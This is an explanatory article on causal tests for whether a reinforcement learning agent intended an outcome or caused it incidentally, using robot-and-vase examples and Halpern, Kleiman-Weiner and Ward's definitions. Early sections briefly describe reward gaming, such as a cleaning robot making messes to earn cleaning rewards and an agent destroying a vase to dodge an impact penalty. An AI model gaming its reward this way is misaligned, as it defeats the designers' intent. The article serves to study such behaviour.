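# Intended and incidental side effects in reinforcement learning agents: causal tests for whether an outcome was a reason for acting

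## Side effects, reasons for acting and causal models

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical reward. It often makes changes that its designer never asked for, which AI safety researchers call side effects. A side effect may be one of the agent's reasons for acting or only a by-product of something else the agent was doing. To tell these cases apart, researchers have applied the mathematics of cause and effect to the old philosophical question of what it is to do something for a reason.

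In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues give the standard example of a side effect, in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. They attribute this to indifference. Because the reward ignores the vase, even a tiny gain on the task can make the robot choose a route that breaks it. A robot whose designer had mistakenly rewarded it for breaking vases would knock the vase over too, and someone who watched each robot cross the room once would see no difference.

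Rewards that favour damage are easy to write by accident. artint.info's *Social Impact*, a textbook section on deploying reinforcement learning, points out that a cleaning robot rewarded for each mess it cleans might do best by making messes first. Safety measures can also encourage damage. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for its potential influence over its surroundings, and noticed that the agent might then destroy a vase to lose the option of breaking it later.

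### Reinforcement learning and the two robots

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the agent observes the state of its environment (where the robot, the box and the vase are) and takes an action, such as moving left. The environment then enters a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. The return is the total reward over a whole run, often with later rewards counting for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return the agent can expect on average.

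A small calculation shows how two reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the room has only two routes, one of four moves and one of six, and rewards are not discounted. A robot called Courier earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point per move. A robot called Breaker earns 10 points for delivering the box and 3 for a broken vase, and loses nothing for moving. Either robot breaks the vase if it takes a route with the vase on it. The returns are as follows.

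| Robot | Vase on the short route: short / long | Vase on the long route: short / long |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 |
| Breaker | 13 / 10 | 10 / 13 |

When the vase is on the short route, both robots take that route and break it. If the vase is moved to the long route, Courier still takes the short route, so the vase stays intact, while Breaker switches to the long route and breaks it.

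The remedies also differ. Moving the vase fixes the problem with Courier but not with Breaker. A penalty for breakage can work on both, but with the vase on the short route it has to exceed 2 points for Courier (the value of the two moves saved) and 3 points for Breaker (the bonus). The obvious repair for Breaker is to delete the bonus, but both routes then earn 10 points and the designer still has to break the tie.

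Much of the early work on side effects focused on robots like Courier. Amodei and colleagues discussed penalising the difference between the world as the agent leaves it and the world as it would have been if the agent had stayed passive. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments that includes a box-pushing task with irreversible side effects, describes most existing approaches as comparisons with this kind of inaction. Such a penalty can discourage the agent from breaking the vase when the reward function omits it. If the reward rises with the damage, the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh that increase.

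Trained agents show the same kind of difference. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses agents that learned CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right end of the level. An agent trained only on such levels and an agent trained with coins in many places both appear to pursue the coin on an ordinary level. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the first agent still ran to the end of the level, while the second found the coin and collected it.

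### Two meanings of "side effect"

AI safety research defines side effects relative to the designer's task, though its wording can suggest that they are relative to the agent's own aims. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to "the agent's intended effects", but its examples suggest that the standard is the designer's task. In one, a self-driving car drives through a puddle at speed and splashes pedestrians because its model covers travel time but not the undesirability of splashing them. The paper also classifies side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and frequency, but none records whether the agent acted for the sake of the effect.

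Philosophers and lawyers define side effects relative to the agent's own aim. For the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, a foreseen side effect is an outcome that the agent expects, and might even welcome, but does not act in order to bring about. It forms no part of her reason for acting, and her action is no less successful if it fails to occur. One of Duff's examples in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* is a man who crosses a snow-covered lawn knowing that he will mark the snow. His walk would not have failed if the snow had somehow stayed smooth.

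On Duff's usage, "intended side effect" is a contradiction. On the AI safety usage, a side effect can be intended, as in Breaker, where the broken vase lies outside the task but the robot chooses its route in order to break it. An intended outcome is one that was among the agent's reasons for acting, whether as an end or as a means. An incidental side effect is one that was not among those reasons, even if the agent foresaw it. An outcome can also be part of the task without being one of the agent's reasons. Getting the coin was the designers' goal in CoinRun, but it was incidental for the agent that ran to the end regardless.

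### Ends, means and foreseen effects

The modern discussion of acting for a reason starts from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She held that an action is intentional if we can ask "Why?" of it in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. O'Brien's *Actions and questions* calls this approach "strikingly social". The central example of Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is a man moving his arm up and down at a pump whose water is poisonous. He moves his arm to pump water, pumps water to fill the supply of a house, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. The last of these answers to "Why?" gives his end, and the earlier ones give his means. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that the man would have reasoned in the reverse order, from the end back to the means.

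Anscombe held that a person who does one thing so that another will happen cannot accept "but if you do that, it won't happen" and keep the same intention. Whether an outcome was a reason for acting therefore depends partly on what the agent believed the action would lead to.

The poisoning is a foreseen effect in the version of the story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). Someone pays the man to pump, he finds out that the water is poisonous, and he carries on for the money. He knows that he is poisoning the household, but he neither intends nor desires it. The encyclopedia still says that he poisons them "intentionally", and Duff would agree, since Duff takes that adverb to assign responsibility. The man is therefore responsible for an outcome that was not one of his reasons for acting, and the causal tests are about reasons.

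The philosopher Donald Davidson described the difficulty that the two robots pose, though he was writing about how reasons explain what people do. On his account, a reason pairs a desire for some end with a belief that the action will achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but he may have gone only for the haircut. Davidson held that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action. Any theory that leaves out causes has to find another way to distinguish that reason from the others the person had, a demand known as Davidson's Challenge.

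One reply to the challenge appeals to what the person would have done in other circumstances. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Mary, who eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would still have eaten it if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts about what she would have done depend on causes inside the mind. Either way, the reply is attractive for studying machines, because an experimenter can change one feature of an option and see whether the machine still chooses it.

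In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman describes three things an intention does in planning, using the example of his own flight home on Sunday evening. First, once he has settled on the flight, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Second, the intention rules out options that conflict with his plans. He can't take the afternoon limousine, for example, because he has arranged to meet a friend that afternoon. Third, the intention guides his actions. If he planned to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will at least try to take one.

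Agents do not plan to bring about effects that they merely foresee. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) observes that a marathon runner may be sure that the race will wear down his sneakers, but is not disposed to work out how to wear them down. He will plan how to get to the track by nine, even though he does not want that for its own sake, because otherwise he cannot run. Means are therefore intended along with ends. In Bratman's best-known pair of cases, quoted at length in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, a "terror bomber" bombs a school to break the enemy's morale by killing children, while a "strategic bomber" bombs a munitions plant next to a school, knowing that the blast will kill the children inside. Both expect the deaths, but only the terror bomber's plan depends on them.

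Computer scientists took up Bratman's account early. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, wrote the three roles into a formal logic for artificial agents and showed how an agent could avoid intending everything it foresaw. Such a logic helps when a programmer writes down the agent's goals and plans, but a policy learned through reinforcement learning usually has no explicit list of them. Ward and colleagues object that frameworks of beliefs, desires and intentions usually take intention as given without defining it, and do not easily accommodate statistical learning. They instead use a causal model to define the intention *with which* an agent acts, leaving aside plans for the future.

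### The garage fire as a causal model

In their opening example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would.

A structural causal influence model, or SCIM, represents a story like this as a graph with equations. A decision variable stands for what the agent chooses, a utility variable for how well things go from the agent's point of view, and chance variables for everything else. In the garage fire, D is Bob's decision, I is whether the insurance pays, C is what happens to the car, and U is Bob's utility. Arrows run from causes to effects, so the graph has arrows from D to I, from D to C, and from I to U. It has no arrow from C to U because what happens to the car doesn't affect Bob's utility.

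Every variable except the decision has an equation that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from its own background variable, which represents chance. The agent's policy determines the decision instead, and any arrow into the decision shows what the agent can observe before choosing. A probability distribution over the background variables completes the model.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Ward and colleagues. Suppose the insurer honours the claim with probability 0.8 and, independently, Alice's car is next to the garage with probability 0.9. Bob's utility is 1 if he gets the money and 0 otherwise. A setting is one complete assignment of values to the background variables, and there are four here. The policy and the setting together determine everything else. If Bob's policy is to burn the garage, the model gives these results.

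| Setting | Probability | Insurance | Car | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer honours, car near | 0.72 | pays | destroyed | 1 |
| Insurer honours, car away | 0.08 | pays | intact | 1 |
| Insurer refuses, car near | 0.18 | does not pay | destroyed | 0 |
| Insurer refuses, car away | 0.02 | does not pay | intact | 0 |

The expected utility of burning is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8. If Bob leaves the garage alone, the utility is 0 in every setting.

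An intervention changes a variable from outside by replacing its equation. If a crane drops a load on Alice's car, the new equation sets C to "destroyed" whatever Bob does, and the rest of the model stays the same. This differs from learning that the car is a wreck. In the original model, a burnt-out car is evidence of a fire, and so of a payment to come, but destruction by the crane gives no evidence of either. An intervention can also replace the equation with a new rule instead of a constant, such as one under which the insurer pays only when lightning starts the fire.

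Reinforcement learning fits this scheme if the choice of a whole policy counts as a single decision. For both robots, an arrow runs from the policy to the vase, but only Breaker has an arrow from the vase to the utility. Courier's utility depends on the number of moves. A SCIM can describe either the agent's beliefs about its situation or the situation itself. Ward and colleagues use it in both ways, because a person's intentions depend on what the person believes, while an experimenter can intervene only on the real environment.

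### Why causing and foreseeing an outcome are not enough

Knowing what an action caused is not enough to identify the agent's reason for acting, because actions also cause side effects. In an example from Davidson, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. He had no reason to alert the burglar. Adding the condition that the agent wanted the outcome helps little. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone to kill him and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the death and caused it, yet it would be odd to say that he killed the victim intentionally, because he planned to kill him with the bullet, not by causing a stampede.

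Requiring foresight for intent rules out the burglar but still counts too many effects as intended. Bob knew about the car, the runner knew about the sneakers, and the man at the pump knew about the poison. Ward and colleagues describe a case in which the foreseen effect is the opposite of the aim. A robotic surgeon operates on a patient whose chance of surviving is low with surgery and zero without it, and the patient dies. The operation caused the death, and death was always the most likely result, but the robot operated to save the patient. To assign blame, lawyers sometimes extend "intent" to effects that a person was almost certain to cause, but this doesn't establish what the person was acting for.

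In the graph of the garage fire, causing the loss of the car and foreseeing it both concern the arrow from D to C, either in the world or in Bob's beliefs. Neither standard covers the link between the outcome and Bob's utility, which is where the car and the insurance money differ. Causation and foresight still matter as requirements. Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, an agent intends only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world.

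A connection to utility is not enough to show that an outcome was a reason for acting. In a causal graph of Larry's trip, arrows run from his decision to the haircut and to the cream soda, and from each of these to his utility. Both are therefore possible reasons, but the graph alone doesn't show which one motivated him. Finding that out requires the model's equations and a comparison with what else he might have done. The causal tests check whether he would still have gone to Gus if the haircut had been guaranteed anyway.

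## Asking whether the agent would still act if the outcome were guaranteed

Suppose Larry had been guaranteed the haircut even if he stayed at home. If he would then have stayed, he went to Gus for the haircut, but if he would still have gone, something else was enough to make him go. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical definition of intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They wanted to judge when a person or a machine is morally responsible for an outcome, which on their account depends on whether the agent caused the outcome, how blameworthy the agent is for it, and whether the agent intended it.

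Their definition applies to an agent that has a utility function, assigns a probability to each setting of a causal model, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. These assumptions make the question about Larry answerable, because an analyst can work out what the agent would have done in other circumstances by changing the model and finding which action then has the highest expected utility. A reinforcement learning agent fits these assumptions, with the return as its utility, to the extent that training has taught it to maximise the return.

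### Why testing one outcome at a time fails

In the simple version of the test, an agent intended an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply it to Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Rufus's death would raise Louis's utility by 100 units, going to jail would lower it by 200, and Sibella's death would not change it. Louis would not plant the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, but he would still plant it if it made no difference to whether Sibella died. The test therefore correctly classifies Rufus's death as intended and Sibella's as incidental.

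Now suppose Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and values each death at 50. If Rufus is about to die of a heart attack, Louis still plants the bomb, because Sibella's death is worth 50. If Sibella is about to die anyway, he still plants it to kill Rufus. On the simple test he intended neither death, although their deaths are all he wanted. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adapts the problem to a plane owner who holds two insurance policies on the plane and blows it up. Either payout would be reason enough, so neither counts as intended when tested alone.

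The bomb might make no difference to whether Rufus dies. He might die whatever Louis does, as with the heart attack, or survive whatever Louis does, perhaps because he is wearing a bomb-proof vest. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention both possibilities, but their final definition uses only the first. The analyst guarantees an outcome by giving the variable the value it would have had under the agent's actual choice, and then checks whether the agent still has a reason to make that choice.

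An earlier version of the test, in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015), removed outcomes instead of guaranteeing them. It uses influence diagrams, which are graphs much like that of a SCIM. The test starts from the policy with the highest expected utility and finds its "best foreseen outcome", the full course of events for which utility multiplied by probability is greatest. It then looks for a smallest set of nodes whose removal from the diagram would change the best policy. Those nodes, with their foreseen values, make up the intention.

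Their main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and someone can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. Throwing the switch is still the best policy if the nodes for the man are removed, but there is no reason to throw it if the nodes for the five people are removed. The agent therefore intended to save the five, and the man's death was incidental. Ashton finds the idea of removing a node ambiguous, and restates it as requiring that the node not take its foreseen value.

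Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also compared their model with human judgement. They asked 100 people online about a man called Hank who throws the switch, in eleven arrangements with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on the tracks. In every arrangement, people were more likely to think that Hank acted to save those on the main track than to kill those on the side track. The full model, which added assumptions about what Hank might want and had five adjustable parameters, fitted this one set of answers with a correlation of 0.97. The experiment is good evidence that the test resembles the way people attribute intentions in trolley stories, but it is not direct evidence about why any real agent acts.

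### Intending to affect a variable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner kept the idea of a smallest set of outcomes but rebuilt the test using causal models and guarantees. They first define what it means to intend to *affect* a variable, such as whether Rufus dies, and later address which of its values the agent wanted.

Suppose that the agent does a. The reference set, written REF(a), contains the alternative actions with which the analyst compares a, and never contains a itself. Let O be the variable or variables in question. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if there is a set O′, which includes O and possibly other variables, that meets two conditions:

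(a) EU(a) ≤ the highest value of EU(a′, with O′ as under a) for any a′ in REF(a)

(b) for every strictly smaller subset O\* of O′, EU(a) > the highest value of EU(a′, with O\* as under a) for any a′ in REF(a)

The left-hand side of condition (a) is the expected utility (EU) of a, the action the agent took. The right-hand side is the expected utility of doing a′ instead, with every variable in O′ given the value it would have had under a. All the other variables follow from a′ as usual. If some alternative is then at least as good as a, the variables in O′ are enough to explain why the agent preferred a.

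In an uncertain world, the analyst applies the guarantee separately in each setting. In the garage fire, burning the garage has an expected utility of 0.8 for Bob. If the analyst guarantees the insurance money, the insurer pays in the two settings where it would have honoured the claim, whether or not Bob burns the garage, and still refuses in the other two. Leaving the garage alone then also has an expected utility of 0.8, so condition (a) holds. If the analyst instead guarantees that Alice's car is destroyed, leaving the garage alone still has an expected utility of 0, so the condition fails. Bob therefore intended to affect the payment but not the car.

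The larger set O′ solves the problem of Louis's two victims. If there is no risk of jail, planting the bomb is worth 100 to him. If only Rufus's death or only Sibella's is guaranteed, staying at home is worth 50. If both are guaranteed, staying at home is worth 100, as much as planting the bomb. Neither death meets condition (a) alone, but the two together do, so Louis intended to affect both.

There can be more than one such set. If planting the bomb carries a 30% chance of jail, it is worth 100 − 60 = 40. Guaranteeing either death alone makes staying at home worth 50, so Louis would stay there. Each death is therefore a set of its own, and he again intended both.

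Condition (b), minimality, keeps incidental effects from counting as intended just because they are grouped with real reasons. When Louis cares only about Rufus, guaranteeing both deaths would keep him at home, but so would guaranteeing Rufus's death alone. The pair is therefore not minimal, and Sibella's death does not count as intended.

The smaller subsets include the empty set, for which the analyst guarantees nothing. Condition (b) then requires a to be strictly better than every alternative in the reference set, so an agent that is indifferent between two options intends no outcome by picking one of them. If the designer deletes Breaker's bonus and leaves the two routes tied, any vase Breaker then breaks is an incidental side effect.

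Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an intended *action* separately. The agent must have performed the action, must have had at least one other available, and must have had none with a higher expected utility, so ties are allowed here. This definition excludes some accidents. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Given what Louis believed, running over the pedestrian had a lower expected utility than not doing so. He therefore did not intend to run over the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle by doing so.

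### Four robots and a vase

This test distinguishes between Breaker and Courier, the two robots in the previous section. If the vase on the short route is guaranteed to break whichever route the robot takes, Breaker earns 13 points either way, so it no longer has a reason to prefer the short route. Courier's returns stay the same, so it still prefers the short route. But delivering the box does not count as intended for either robot, because both routes deliver it. To test whether a robot intends to reach its goal, the analyst has to include staying put as an option.

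A robot in a room has three options. The short route carries a 4-point penalty, reaches the goal and breaks a vase. The long route carries a 6-point penalty, reaches the goal and leaves the vase intact. Staying put carries no penalty and achieves nothing. Four robots face this choice, and they differ only in what they value.

| Robot | Value of reaching the goal | Value of a broken vase | Short route | Long route | Stay |
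|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 10 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

All four agents take the short route and break the vase, and three of them earn the same return. The next table shows what each would do if the analyst guaranteed the broken vase, the goal, or both. The numbers are the returns from the short route, the long route and staying, in that order.

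| Robot | Broken vase guaranteed | Goal guaranteed | Both guaranteed | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 / 4 / 0: short | 6 / 4 / 10: stay | 6 / 4 / 10: stay | goal |
| B | 6 / 4 / 10: stay | 6 / −6 / 0: short | 6 / 4 / 10: stay | broken vase |
| C | 6 / 4 / 5: short | 6 / −1 / 5: short | 6 / 4 / 10: stay | goal and broken vase |
| D | 5 / 3 / −1: short | 5 / 4 / 10: stay | 5 / 3 / 9: stay | goal |

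When the analyst guarantees the broken vase and nothing else, only B changes its choice. It stays where it is because it had no other reason to move. A and D carry on as before and stop only when they have the goal. The breakage is incidental for both, even though D is penalized for it. D breaks the vase because it loses only 1 point by doing so and would lose 2 by taking the detour.

C is in the same position as Louis with his two victims. If the vase is already broken, C still gains 5 − 4 = 1 point by going to the goal. If the goal is already reached, C still gains 1 point by going to break the vase. C stays put only when the analyst guarantees both outcomes, so both were among its reasons.

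Brief statements of the test often leave out the sets. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' version and restates it in practical terms as whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed. If so, the agent intended the outcome, provided that its original choice was strictly the best. If not, the agent may still have intended it. For example, C took the short route partly to break the vase, but would have taken the same route if the vase had already been broken.

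### From the variable to the outcome

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value that results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a case like that of the robotic surgeon. A doctor removes part of a cancer patient's lung, believing that nothing else can save the patient and knowing that the operation might be fatal. The patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the patient to die.

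They therefore add a second definition. An agent intends to *bring about* a particular value o of the variable O if it intends to affect O, it considers o a possible result of its action, and no other possible result has a higher expected utility. In the lung operation, death and cure are both possible and the doctor prefers a cure, so the doctor intends to bring about the cure.

An agent can intend an outcome that never happens. Ashton counts this as an advantage of the definition, because the law also punishes failed attempts. The outcome also does not have to come about in the way the agent planned. On this definition, Davidson's gunman intended his victim's death, even though the wild pigs did the killing. The definition does not settle whether he killed the victim intentionally.

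The requirement that the outcome be the best possible one is hard to defend. Someone who buys a lottery ticket would be happy with any prize over $10,000, and the doctor might be happy with ten years of remission, but under this requirement only the jackpot and the complete cure can count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this. They suggest that when success is unlikely we usually speak of what a person "hopes" for, and that it may then make sense to include all reasonably good outcomes. Ashton also finds the requirement extreme, and Ward and colleagues later replaced this part of the definition.

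The definition also applies to situations with several agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a pair of robots, one of which patrols whenever it sees the other moving quickly. The patrol obstructs the fast robot and lowers its payoff. But the patrolling robot would have no incentive to patrol if its own payoff were guaranteed, so that payoff is enough to explain its choice, and the obstruction is incidental.

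### The choice of reference set

So far the reference set has contained every other action, as in earlier work with influence diagrams. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found that this choice sometimes gives the wrong answer. Their example is Daniel, a philanthropist who cares equally about schools and health clinics and gains 1 unit of utility for each one he supports. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, while programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Running either programme reduces his utility by 1 unit. Daniel can also do nothing, which gives him 0 utility.

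| What the analyst guarantees | Programme 1 | Programme 2 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Daniel chooses programme 1. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, he would switch to programme 2 to get an extra clinic, so the schools alone form a minimal set. Guaranteeing the 4 clinics does not change his choice, and the schools and clinics together are not minimal because guaranteeing the schools is enough to make him switch. By this test, Daniel intended to support the schools but not the clinics, which seems wrong for someone who cares about both equally.

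Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that the reference set should contain only the default, doing nothing. Guaranteeing just one of the outcomes then makes doing nothing worth 5 or 4, both less than 8, but guaranteeing both makes it worth 9. With this change, Daniel counts as having intended to support both.

Their example of two jobs shows the same dependence without an obviously wrong answer. A man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, take one that pays $1,000 and pleases his parents, or not work at all. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and working itself −1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7. Compared with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because not working would be at least as good only if both outcomes were guaranteed. Compared with the second job, he intended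 only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money in either job.

These verdicts are compatible if they answer different questions. The man had two reasons to work rather than stay idle, the money and his girlfriend, but he took this job rather than the other one for his girlfriend alone. Peet (2022), in *Contrastive Intentions*, argues on independent philosophical grounds that intention always relates an agent, an action and an alternative, so that a person intends to do one thing *rather than* another. On that view, the test goes wrong in Daniel's case because it compares his choice with two alternatives at once. Condition (a) holds as soon as any one alternative becomes good enough, and the schools alone make programme 2 good enough. This hides his reason for doing anything at all. If the analyst tests the alternatives separately, then Daniel chose programme 1 over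 programme 2 for the sake of the schools, and over doing nothing for the sake of both.

Leaving out an alternative can also hide a reason for acting. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin its new shoes, or do nothing. The agent assigns 10 to each life saved, −10.5 to ruining the shoes, and −1 to the time and trouble of a rescue. Saving George is worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5, so the agent saves George.

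Compared with doing nothing, the agent intended only to save George. If the reference set also includes rescuing Tom and Jim, the agent intended to avoid ruining the shoes as well, because that rescue would be worth 19 if the shoes were guaranteed to stay intact. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the reference set may need to include both the default and what society regards as the moral choice.

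The test can give the wrong answer for robot B if the analyst compares the short route only with the long one, on the grounds that the robot has to go somewhere. If the vase is guaranteed to break, the long route is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to B, still less than the short route's 6. Guaranteeing the goal as well does not raise that value. No set of outcomes meets condition (a), so B appears not to have intended to break the vase, although the vase is all it cares about apart from the number of moves. The test fails because the short route also saves B two moves, and the model has no variable for this. If the analyst adds one and guarantees both the broken vase and a move penalty of 4 points, the long route is worth 6 and the test counts breaking the vase among B's reasons.

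Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, identifies the reference set as an important difference between Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition and its forerunner. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the objection that the choice of reference set leaves too much to the analyst. They reply that people often compare their actions with doing nothing or with what others expect of them, and that a short list of alternatives saves computation. They also accept that people may disagree about the right model. It is safest to report the alternatives used along with the verdict, because "the robot did not intend to break the vase" can be true relative to one alternative and false relative to another.

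### Means that the agent also values for themselves

Guaranteeing a variable also brings about whatever that variable causes, which helps the test identify ordinary means as well as ends. Suppose a student cares only about getting a job, which has a utility of 10 for her and which she will get if her grades are good. Studying lowers her utility by 1. If the job were guaranteed, she would not study. If good grades were guaranteed, she would get the job without studying, so again she would not study. She therefore intended both the grades, as a means, and the job, as an end.

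The test fails when the student also values the grades for themselves, a case that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss and credit to Sander Beckers. The grades and the job are now worth 10 each, and studying is worth 19. If the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth only 10, so she would still study. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20, so she would not study. The grades therefore form a minimal set alone, while the job is not enough alone and is superfluous alongside the grades. The test implies that she did not intend to get a job, even though she valued it as much as the grades.

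The paper's reply is to separate the grades from the satisfaction they bring. It adds a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which good grades cause, and attaches the 10 points to that instead. Guaranteeing either the accomplishment or the job alone makes not studying worth 10. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 20, so the two form a minimal set and the job counts as intended. The grades still form a set of their own because they are a means to both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also rely on splitting one variable into two in a version of the trolley problem where hitting the man stops the trolley.

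The repair works, but the original model had too few variables even though it contained nothing false about the student, and the authors could tell only because they already knew its verdict was wrong. An analyst studying an unfamiliar machine may not know the right verdict. The same problem can arise whenever a designer rewards an agent for both an intermediate result and a final result that follows from it.

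Ashton raises a related worry about the utility function. To test whether the owner of the bombed plane intended to collect the insurance, the analyst has to know how much the owner would value a payout if the plane never exploded. A payout without an explosion cannot occur in the story, and Ashton asks whether a utility function that covers it would already contain causal information. The vase robots don't have this problem, because a vase can be broken before a robot moves and the reward function still applies. The problem is more serious when the analyst has to estimate an agent's preferences from its behaviour, because the behaviour gives no direct evidence about situations that never arise.

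Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that real agents do not come with complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes a lot of computation. They also acknowledge that maximising expected utility may be the wrong rule, and suggest trying the definitions with others, such as maximin, which chooses the action whose worst result is least bad.

### How hard the test is to compute

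Checking whether an agent intended an action is easy, because it takes polynomial time: the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of settings and actions. Checking whether it intended an outcome is harder, because the analyst has to find a set of variables that meets condition (a) and then show that every smaller subset fails. Each subset has to be checked because an extra guarantee can make an alternative worse as well as better, as the broken vase does for D, so even when one subset fails, a smaller one inside it may still meet the condition.

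Problems of this form ("there is a set such that all its subsets…") typically belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended to bring about an outcome is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ. Under the definition of causation they use, deciding whether one event is part of the cause of another is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

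The problem becomes manageable if the agent is trying to affect only a few things at once. If no set needs more than a fixed number k of variables, the computation time is polynomial in the number of variables and actions, with degree k. A model with 20 outcome variables has 1,048,576 possible sets, but only 1,351 contain three variables or fewer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a small k is realistic because, in practice, few outcomes determine an agent's utility.

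In reinforcement learning, the number of alternatives also grows quickly. Ward and colleagues compare whole policies instead of single actions, and an agent with four actions in each of ten states already has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies that involve no randomness. Learning algorithms can look for a good policy without listing them all, but each set of guarantees changes the environment, so the analyst has to find the best policy again. Testing only the outcomes that look suspicious to save work is risky with a robot like C, because leaving out one of its reasons can hide the other. If the analyst's list contains the vase but not the goal, C takes the short route with or without the guarantee, and the broken vase looks incidental.

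## Identifying which outcomes were intended and in which circumstances

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test identifies the variables an agent meant to affect, such as whether a patient lives. They counted a particular outcome of such a variable as intended only if it was the best one possible, which excludes much of what people act for. Ward and colleagues dropped that requirement. They kept the guarantees and the minimal sets, but applied each guarantee only in certain settings. Their test therefore identifies both an outcome and the circumstances in which the agent intended it. They call this subjective intention, because the analyst works it out from the agent's own causal model and utility function.

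### From one outcome to several

Ward and colleagues introduce their definition through three informal versions. In the simplest, an agent acted in order to cause an outcome if some alternative action would have been just as good for the agent, had that alternative been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intended them to grow. By the same definition, the robotic surgeon whose patient dies did not intend the death. Withholding surgery would become more attractive if the patient were guaranteed to survive without it, but not if the patient were guaranteed to die.

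The simplest version fails when an agent has more reasons than it needs to act. Alice also donates to charity. She wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but she would keep her money if the donation brought only one of these benefits. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter. Suppose, for illustration, that each benefit is worth 4 to her, the newsletter is worth nothing and the donation costs her 6. Donating is then worth 12 − 6 = 6. If the analyst guarantees her the tax deduction, keeping the money is worth only 4, so she still donates. She also donates if the analyst guarantees either of the other benefits instead, so this version implies that she intended none of the three.

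As with Louis and his two victims, the solution is to guarantee several outcomes together and find the smallest sets that are enough to change the agent's choice. Guaranteeing any two of Alice's three benefits makes keeping the money worth 8, more than the 6 she gets from donating. Each benefit is in two of these pairs, so she intended all three. She did not intend the newsletter, because adding it to a pair changes nothing and so it is not in any of the smallest sets.

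The simplest version gives the wrong answer only when the benefits that remain after one is guaranteed still justify the action. If the donation cost Alice 9, donating would be worth a net 3, so guaranteeing a single benefit worth 4 would stop her, and the simplest version would give the right answer.

### Outcomes in particular settings

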